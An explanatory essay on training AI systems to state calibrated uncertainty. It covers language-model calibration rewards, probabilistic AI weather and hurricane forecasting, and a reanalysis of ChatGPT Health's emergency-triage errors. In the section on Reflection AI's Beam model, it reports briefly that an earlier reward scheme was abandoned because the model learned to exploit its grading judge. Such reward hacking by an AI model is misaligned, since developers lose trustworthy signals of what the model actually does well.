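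In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and found it slightly less accurate with RLCR than with correctness-only training, answering 54.8% of mathematics questions correctly compared with 56.9%. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with correctness-only training.

The paper's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The model loses points for any gap between the two when its answer is right, and for being confident in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 56.5%, and over half of it on the Llama model, which reached 56.7%. On unfamiliar tests, calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama.

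However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer gets the highest reward by stating its honest confidence. If both penalties have the same weight as the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating about 48%. Smaller weights lower this figure by less. RL-ARC may therefore work partly by lowering every stated confidence, which helps overconfident models but would harm one that was already calibrated or too cautious.

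Another approach is to train the answer and the confidence separately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes one such method, DCPO, whose developers separate the two goals because they say the goals conflict during training. Damani and colleagues have some evidence against separation. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied the calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held up, but the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning both together may help, or that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point. Which approach works better is unsettled and may depend on the model.

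In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) also kept the answer fixed while training the confidence, but they trained it to match an estimated probability instead of a single outcome. A single outcome is a poor guide to a probability, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right counts as either 1 or 0. The researchers had the model answer each training question several times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, using a quantity called entropy. They then used questions with known answers to convert this variation into a probability of error, and rewarded the model for stating a figure close to it.

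On general-knowledge questions, this method gave a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a reward based on the Brier score alone. On school mathematics, which the model had not trained on, the errors were 0.03 and 0.33 respectively. The two methods ranked answers about equally well, so the entropy targets mainly improved the scale of the confidences. The experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also probably misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same false birthday every time, its target confidence will be high.

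### Several answers instead of one

If a model gives only one diagnosis, at 40% confidence, a doctor doesn't learn which other diagnoses make up the remaining 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. During training, the model earns a point for each correct answer and loses the average of the three squared gaps between its confidence in an answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing blood, the model suggested tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

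They tested the method on simulated medical cases in which several diagnoses can be reasonable. The model's three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case. A single-answer RLCR model asked three times averaged 0.65, partly because it often repeated itself, and it generated more than twice as much text. However, the three-answer model's first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Confidence in the first choice was well calibrated under both methods.

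Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing. The correct answer was among the model's three answers only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. But they tended to add up to 100%, as if one of the answers had to be right. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Readers of such a list should therefore check whether it leaves any probability for "none of these".

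### Training for a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer. It was unclear whether one model could learn to follow different targets, because in an earlier attempt to train this, the model made about as many errors whatever the target. He, He and colleagues traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm and fixed it (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026).

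The algorithm generates a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each reply's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half are abstentions, which score 0. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is −0.5, and each reply is 0.5 from it. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and each reply is 4.5 from the average. After the division, the distance is 1 either way, so the larger penalty has no effect on training. Only groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference between the penalties, and those groups were rare.

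He and colleagues removed the division, but this made the penalties for questions with high targets so large that those questions could dominate training. The researchers therefore gradually scaled down both the rewards and the penalties for those questions during training. By the end, with a target *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*. The break-even probability stayed at *t* because both were scaled equally.

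The method is called RLEC. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target. Models trained by older methods hardly changed their behaviour.

An alternative to RLEC is to train a model with RLCR and have software hide any answer whose confidence is below the target. He et al. compared the two methods using a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to each target. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR with a threshold scored slightly higher than RLEC (0.235 against 0.214), although its answers fell further short of the targets. At 30 billion, RLEC scored higher and came closer to meeting the targets. RLCR also gave confidence only in round figures such as 0.8 and 0.9,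 so users could not set the threshold more finely.

He and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related. Suppose a user's target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the software shows an answer whenever its confidence *q* is at least the target. A right answer earns 1 − *t* for each target *t* up to *q*, which comes to *q* − *q*²/2 when averaged over all targets. A wrong answer loses *t* for each of those targets, an average loss of *q*²/2. Doubling these amounts gives the RLCR rewards, 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore suits a general-purpose tool, whose users' targets nobody knows in advance. RLEC suits a tool whose user can state a target, and it spares the user from applying a threshold.

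### Calibration training in a large model

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes related training of a complete open model with 501 billion parameters. Beam answered short factual questions from memory, and a second model graded the answers. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering scored higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. These questions made up about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

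Beam rarely abstained at first, so reinforcement learning would have had few abstentions to reinforce. Reflection AI therefore began by training it on examples selected based on what an earlier version of Beam could and couldn't answer. Two thirds of these examples were abstentions. For the reinforcement learning, Reflection AI then picked questions on which the model's replies earned different rewards.

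An earlier version of Reflection AI's reward had five levels and scored confident and hedged answers separately. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording. The model learned to exploit the judge, and Reflection AI dropped the scheme. RLCR avoids this particular problem by having the model state its confidence as a number, which a judge doesn't have to interpret.

The training reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions Beam could already answer stayed about the same. Longer reasoning also led to fewer errors. When the model reasoned for longer, it wrongly answered 41% of the test questions it had declined after brief reasoning before reinforcement learning, and 12% afterwards. Reflection AI points out that Beam gained no new knowledge and gave fewer wrong answers without giving more right ones.

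This is good evidence that calibration training can work in a large model, but only for abstention at a single threshold. It does not show that Beam can state an accurate probability. Damani and colleagues trained their small model with the same three rewards, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. Training a model only to judge whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50% does not reward it for distinguishing 60% from 95%.

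### What a calibrated number leaves out

All these methods need questions whose answers someone can check. RLEC and RLCR could in principle train a model on old bridge inspections if engineers later established which girders were sound. Nobody can record a correct answer for how likely someone is to regret a divorce, so these methods could not train a model to estimate that.

Even with an answer key, the model learns to estimate the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, but the key lists "Lithuanian-born French", and the program that graded the training answers required an exact match. A model trained this way may learn to state less confidence when an answer has several possible wordings, even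 if it is sure of the fact.

A single number also doesn't show why the model is unsure. RLCR's written analysis might, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is right. One mathematics problem asked how many different films five friends had seen, some all together and others in smaller groups. The model didn't subtract the films that the smaller groups had shared, and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis gave the problem's wording as a reason for doubt and put confidence at 60%. Some doubt was justified, but anyone who followed the analysis would have reread the question instead of checking the subtraction.

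The reward also does not require the model to name missing evidence, although training with paragraphs removed may teach it to be less confident when evidence is missing.

A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a particular kind of case. Suppose a tool gives 70% confidence to 100 verdicts on bridges, and 70 prove right. Its overall calibration error is zero. But if it was right about 45 of 50 steel bridges and only 25 of 50 concrete ones, its confidence was 20 points too low for steel and 20 points too high for concrete.

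The results of Damani and colleagues on the six unfamiliar tests show something similar.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
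| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The RLCR model was mostly too confident about obscure facts and too cautious on common-sense questions. The correctness-only model looks better calibrated on common-sense questions only because it was nearly always very confident and the questions were easy. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

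RLEC has the same weakness. Across all test questions, the 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. On obscure facts, it fell short by 37 points, and it would have scored higher by declining every question.

A hospital or county can't assume that a published calibration error applies to its own cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends checking calibration on data the model has not trained on, and the check should cover each important type of case separately. Estimating a success rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 cases, so checking five confidence bands each for steel and concrete bridges would take about 800 bridges whose true condition is known.

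## Weather forecasting: training for the average or for the range of outcomes

Weather models make enormous numbers of predictions, and meteorologists know within days roughly how far off each one was. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicts 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at each of about a million points on the globe. Developers have trained such models either to give one best forecast or to generate a range of possible ones, and the two kinds of training produce visibly different weather maps.

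### Why squared error favours the average

Suppose a storm will pass a coastal town either 100 km to the left or 100 km to the right, with equal odds. Under squared error, a forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome. A forecast of the left-hand track misses by either 0 or 200 km, so its average penalty is 20,000. A forecast that the storm will pass through the town always misses by 100 km, so its penalty is 10,000. The middle track therefore scores best, even though the storm will not take it.

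For any forecast *x*, the expected squared error is (*x* − μ)² + σ², where μ is the mean of the possible outcomes and σ² is their variance. Only the first term depends on the forecast, so forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error.

A weather model trained to minimise squared error averages the possible weather at each point on the map. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two villages, bringing winds of 40 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. Forecasting the full storm at one village gives no error if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the squared error is 40² at each village, or 3,200 in total, because the forecast puts a storm at the calm village and misses the one at the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The full-storm forecast has an average squared error of 1,600, whereas forecasting 20 metres per second at both villages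 always gives 800, so the model learns to predict two half-strength storms.

Wind direction makes this worse, because the models predict the east-west and north-south parts of the wind separately. In the northern hemisphere, the town in the middle gets a southerly gale if the storm passes to the west and a northerly one if it passes to the east, and the two average out to calm. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average.

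Squared error is still a reasonable objective for someone who wants a single estimate of Tuesday's temperature. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 39 years of past weather. The model takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, predicts the next six hours, and feeds its predictions back in to reach ten days. It beat the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time. ECMWF produces that forecast by running a physics-based model on a supercomputer.

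That comparison could have been unfair, since GraphCast's forecasts grew blurrier at longer range and blurring reduces squared error. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its error. GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets, so little of its lead came from blurring.

Running such a model many times doesn't recover the range of outcomes. Centres that use physics-based models start them from many slightly different versions of the current weather to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. Price and colleagues did the same with GraphCast, but its forecasts stayed too close together, making the ensemble overconfident. The GraphCast ensemble beat ECMWF's on only 27% of targets.

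### Scoring a range

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole range of forecasts against the one outcome that occurs:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is the outcome, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. The score is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores for the storm near the town, in kilometres.

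| Forecast | Distance to outcome | Half the distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the town | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 km left, for certain | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 km left or right, 50% each | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 km left (80%) or right (20%) | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 50 km left or right, 50% each | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 150 km left or right, 50% each | 150 | 75 | 75 |

The two-track forecast with the correct odds scores best. Moving the tracks closer together or further apart, or getting the odds wrong, makes the score worse, so a model can't improve its score by exaggerating its uncertainty. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, equal to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For each point along the coast, the forecast implies a probability that the storm will pass to the left of it, and CRPS adds up the squared gaps between those probabilities and what happened.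 The calibration reward for language models applies the same squared penalty to a single yes-or-no question.

During training, a model typically produces a few forecasts from the same starting weather, each with different random numbers. With only two forecasts, the version of CRPS that corrects for small ensembles gives no penalty if one forecast is exactly right, however wrong the other is, because the second forecast's distance from the outcome and its distance from the first forecast cancel out. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) fixed this by mixing in 5% of the uncorrected score, which still penalises the wrong forecast.

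### Models that generate a range

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, generates a range of forecasts without using CRPS. It is a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process to reach 15 days. Starting from different noise produces a different forecast. The individual maps were sharp, but when Price and colleagues averaged 50 of them, the result was blurry, much like GraphCast's single forecast.

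ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN train on CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which combines four separately trained networks and produces each forecast step in one pass, without GenCast's repeated refinement. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, about an eighth of GenCast's time.

| Model | Training objective | Compared with | Result |
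|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Squared error | ECMWF's single forecast | Lower squared error on 90% of targets |
| GenCast | Removing noise | ECMWF's ensemble | Better CRPS on 97% of targets |
| AIFS-CRPS | CRPS | ECMWF's ensemble | 5–20% better for most quantities above the surface |
| FGN | CRPS | GenCast | Better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average |

A better forecast of the range of outcomes is most useful to people who must act on small probabilities. Price and colleagues use a version of the break-even rule: prepare for a cyclone whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%. They measure a forecast's value on a scale where relying on long-run frequencies scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. At the 1% threshold, GenCast's cyclone forecasts scored 11% higher than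 those of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five.

The number of forecasts also matters. These models estimate the probability of a cyclone in a given place as the share of their forecasts that put one there. With 50 forecasts, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, which is too coarse for a 1% threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's cyclone system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

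### How much the objective explains

These models differ in size, data and design as well as in training objective. The closest to a controlled comparison is between AIFS-CRPS and ECMWF's earlier AIFS, which has largely the same architecture but was trained on squared error. In ten-day wind forecasts, AIFS-CRPS kept fine detail that the earlier model had largely lost.

Lang and colleagues made two other relevant changes. They fed random noise into the network, but noise alone could not have produced a useful range. Under squared error, random variation only adds to the expected penalty, so the network would learn to ignore the noise. Training with CRPS also needs the noise to produce a range, because without it the network always gives the same forecast, and its CRPS is just that forecast's distance from the outcome. They also removed fine detail from the previous weather map before adding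 the predicted change. This can't explain the sharper forecasts, since a version without this step had too much fine detail. The best explanation is the objective combined with the noise.

Forecasts with sharp maps can still have the wrong spread. Outside the tropics, AIFS-CRPS's forecasts of some quantities were too spread out for the size of their errors. Lang and colleagues think the cause was the starting conditions, which ECMWF had designed for its less accurate physics model.

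The weights in a training objective also affect where a model forecasts well. GraphCast and AIFS-CRPS were both trained with little weight on the stratosphere, and both did worse there than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. When Lam and colleagues excluded the two highest levels they had tested, the share of comparisons in which GraphCast was significantly better rose from 90% to 99.7%.

FGN's lead over GenCast is harder to attribute to CRPS, because each of FGN's four networks has about three times as many parameters as GenCast, and FGN predicts in 6-hour steps instead of 12-hour ones. Alet and colleagues also built a single network of GenCast's size with 12-hour steps, trained to predict only one step ahead. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets, but its average lead was 2.7%, compared with 6.5% for the full FGN. Training it on longer sequences raised the lead to 4%. Since GenCast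 also generates a range of outcomes, this experiment compares two ways of producing a range and provides little evidence about squared error.

CRPS also doesn't measure whether forecasts for different places fit together, because the developers apply it to each place separately. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of two villages, with equal odds. A model that tossed a separate coin for each village would get the best possible score at both, yet a quarter of its forecasts would contain two storms and another quarter none. FGN largely avoids this by using the same 32 random numbers across the whole globe, so the forecast varies as a whole. To check this, Alet and colleagues scored regional averages and maximums, and FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% and 7.5% respectively. The design doesn't guarantee consistent maps, though. Some of FGN's maps showed a faint honeycomb pattern, and the researchers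 had to replace one network that sometimes produced unstable forecasts.

### Hurricane forecasts

In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on WeatherNext Cyclones, which uses FGN's method. The company trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then tested it on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model's grid squares are 28 km wide. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength needed much finer detail, and nobody fully understands why this model does so well without it.

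Researchers outside Google found a similar advantage for storm tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN and two other AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN gave better location probabilities for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. They also found that the AI models still had weaknesses in their forecasts of storm strength and in the spread of their ensembles.

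AI models tend to make storms far too weak, as one would expect from averaging. Changing the training objective can improve forecasts of strength, but so can correcting the model's output. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) added a simple correction to the output of ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. With it, the model's predictions of maximum wind and minimum pressure became competitive with the best in operational use, from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

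The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in late June 2025. It first tested them with its partners, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). That October, Google DeepMind's model helped the Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest category, while it was still a Category 1 storm. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, found that Google DeepMind's ensemble beat every other model on both track and strength over the whole season, though not on every storm (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Franklin and several of the Center's staff co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

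A separate preliminary count by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami covered 13 storms. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs) gives the average track errors at five days as 165 nautical miles for Google DeepMind's model and 360 for the main US physics model. These figures measure the error in the ensemble's average track, so they don't show whether its range was right. Training for a range may still improve the average track, because each forecast contains a whole storm, and averaging the positions of 50 whole storms gives a clearer track than looking for one storm on a blurred map.

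In 2026 the Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts of storm track and strength. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* cites the Center's director, Michael Brennan, as saying that the model had accurately predicted the strength of many Pacific storms that season.

Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, formed in October. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 storm. The Center had favored the AI model's forecast and predicted Category 2 from its first advisory. According to KSL, Brennan explained that the physics-based models had been inconsistent, while the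 AI models changed less from one run to the next and had a good record.

Stability between runs is weak evidence on its own because a model can be consistently wrong, so its track record matters more. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, warns in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can swing wildly between runs, so specialists still decide which ones to trust for a given storm.

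Later results will be harder to trace to the training objective. Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026 and also uses it in Search and Maps, according to *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The accompanying paper, *WeatherNext 3*, describes new inputs from weather satellites, new training data from ground stations, and hourly forecasts. Any gain over earlier versions could come from these changes.

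### What carries over to language tools

Language models do not have the averaging problem in the same form. Pretraining scores the probabilities they give to each possible next word, so a model that finds two diagnoses about equally likely will name one in some replies and the other in the rest, rather than blend them. A user who asks once therefore sees only one diagnosis. Asking several times gives a rough ensemble, but Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that later training can make the replies agree more often than they should.

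Developers could use CRPS to train a language tool when the answer is a number, such as the load a girder can carry or the weeks a repair will take. But CRPS requires a measure of distance between answers, and there is no obvious one for diagnoses such as tuberculosis and bronchitis. For answers like these, developers can have the model assign a probability to each possible answer, as Puri and colleagues did.

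The supply of outcomes is much harder to reproduce in other fields. McNoldy told KJZZ that he doesn't know why Google DeepMind's model gets its forecasts right, and that this makes him uncomfortable. The Hurricane Center can rely on the model anyway, because every storm adds to a public record of the model's errors. A county engineer using a tool that gives advice on bridges has no such record, and so has a greater need to know the reasons for its advice.

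Acting on advice can also hide whether the advice was right. If an engineer closes a bridge because of a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have held that night's traffic. A hurricane forecast can be checked whether or not people evacuate, because evacuating doesn't change the hurricane's path.

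## ChatGPT Health: the unstated weighing of errors in emergency triage

People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital rarely report back, so this kind of advice has no public record of errors like the one for hurricane forecasts. Researchers test it on invented patients instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the tool recommended an emergency department in fewer than half of the clear emergencies.

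### What the test found

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians judged how urgent each of the 60 cases was. Half of the cases had a single correct answer. In the other half, which the study calls edge cases, two neighbouring answers were acceptable.

The researchers sent each case to the tool 16 times, for a total of 960 conversations. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated somebody's false reassurance or false alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport. In every message, they told the tool to use only the information given and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. The table shows the results for the clear cases.

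| Correct answer | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The tool missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, and in each of them it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

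Those 64 conversations covered only two illnesses. The tool missed the emergency in 28 of 32 conversations about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it made the right choice all 128 times. Across both tests, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%.

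In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objects that 960 conversations are not 960 separate tests if details like race hardly affect the answers. So although the 52% figure is strong evidence that the tool mishandled one asthma patient, we can infer little from it about how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the company also said that real conversations often include follow-up questions that can change the assessment, and that people still had to join a waiting list to use the tool. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that the tool would do better in real use, because patients describe their symptoms less completely than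 clinicians do. Neither their argument nor OpenAI's is based on data from real conversations.

### Recovering the weights a model acts on

The tool may have missed emergencies because it lacked medical knowledge. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, propose that it may instead have estimated the risks fairly well but set too high a threshold for sending anyone to hospital. Any such threshold implies how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral.

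To recover the ratio, the researchers ask a model about each patient twice, in separate conversations. In one, they ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs or actions. In the other, they ask only whether the patient should go for emergency care now, yes or no.

Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of 4%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 70%, and sends the last three to hospital. Its threshold lies somewhere between 8% and 15%. By the break-even rule, a threshold *t* implies that a missed emergency is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless referral, so this model's ratio is between 5.7 and 11.5. A model that sent only the last patient would have a ratio between 0.4 and 2.3.

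Real decisions are less tidy, because a model may refer one patient at 12% and keep another at home at 20%. The researchers therefore fit a curve to all the decisions. With *M* and *F* again standing for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and *p* for the model's stated probability, the fitted chance of a referral is

1 / (1 + e^−(*pM* − (1 − *p*)*F*)).

The formula gives 50% at the threshold, where the two choices have equal expected losses. Doubling both *M* and *F* makes the switch from "no" to "yes" more abrupt but doesn't move the threshold, so the researchers report only the ratio *M*/*F*.

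Asking a model what ratio it uses would be simpler but unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, developed the method on four diagnosis problems, including diabetes and fever in children. All the models tested struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their decisions.

If a missed emergency is considered ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, any patient whose risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, should be referred. If it is considered five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

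### The reanalysis of ChatGPT Health

For their main comparison, Yamin and colleagues reduced the four letters to whether the patient needs an emergency department now. They used 576 of the 960 cases, 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. They left out the 384 in which the physicians had accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor's appointment within 48 hours.

ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of these emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that these roughly 50 false alarms were for patients who did need to see a doctor. Of these, 22 were for patients with Bell's palsy, a facial weakness that can look like a stroke.

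Without instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. The models' stated probabilities also ranked patients well by risk, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, including those from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. The researchers concluded that the models differed mostly in their threshold for calling a case an emergency, and much less in diagnostic ability.

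Only someone with unusual priorities would prefer ChatGPT Health's results, which included 33 misses and about 50 false alarms. A model with the worst figure from each range, catching 94% of emergencies with a 28% false-alarm rate, would make about 4 misses and 143 false alarms. That is still better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A model with the best figures, 100% and 12%, would be better even if a miss were only half as bad as a false alarm.

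The researchers then told GPT-5-mini in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, without more needless referrals. The same proportional increase would raise ChatGPT Health's 48% to about 72%. The researchers repeated the analysis on a wider set of 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies and counting the edge cases between C and D as emergencies. The share caught then rose by about 30%, with slightly more needless referrals.

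Some models did not weigh errors as instructed. The researchers tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, with requested ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 came close to the requested ratio even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their weighting when they could not reason before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted theirs in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios.

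These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models hardly reacted to penalties for wrong answers. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Yamin and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language, but in their published sample prompt they list numerical costs, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and ask it to minimise the expected cost. A hospital that wrote only "err on the side of caution" might see a weaker effect.

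### Were the priorities at fault?

The original study contains some good evidence that they were. In edge cases where the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 73% of the time. Both answers were acceptable, so ignorance can't explain this leaning. The tool's explanations also suggest that it noticed important signs. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but gave it little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

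The result with stated costs is weaker evidence than it looks. Lowering a threshold moves a model along its trade-off curve, so it usually catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. If GPT-5-mini caught one and a half times as many emergencies with no extra false alarms, something besides the threshold had probably improved. Yamin and colleagues do report that ChatGPT Health fell below the curve implied by GPT-5-mini's probabilities, meaning that it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini should have caught at the same false-alarm rate. Changing the cost ratio can't close that gap, which was smaller on the wider set of cases. The researchers suggest that the deployed tool may not have followed one consistent weighting.

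ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who could safely stay at home to see a doctor, so reluctance to use medical resources doesn't alone explain its errors either. The reanalysis doesn't show these errors, because it counts a needless appointment as a correct "no" to the question about emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suspect that the tool's answers tend towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because very mild and very severe cases are rare in the training data. A decision with four levels has three thresholds, and the relative harm of advising too little or too much care is different at each, so a tool can be too cautious at one and not cautious enough at another.

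The ketoacidosis cases look more like a gap in knowledge. The tool identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but recommended an appointment, although ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. It sent all 16 patients to the emergency department when given symptoms alone, but missed 5 of 16 when laboratory results were added. Some of its explanations described normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring.

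Irrelevant test results also affected the tool's suicide warnings. When one patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Across 14 versions of suicidal patients, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had. A badly placed threshold could explain why there were too few warnings, but it wouldn't by itself explain why people at lower risk got more of them.

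Poor calibration also makes the recovered ratio harder to interpret, because the ratio depends on the model's stated probabilities and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers every patient to whom it gives at least a 15% risk. It appears to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals at a ratio of 5.7 to 1. But if 45% of the patients it rates at 15% really need emergency care, the ratio it applies in practice is 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to 1. A model that understates risk can therefore appear cautious while failing to refer many patients who need emergency care.

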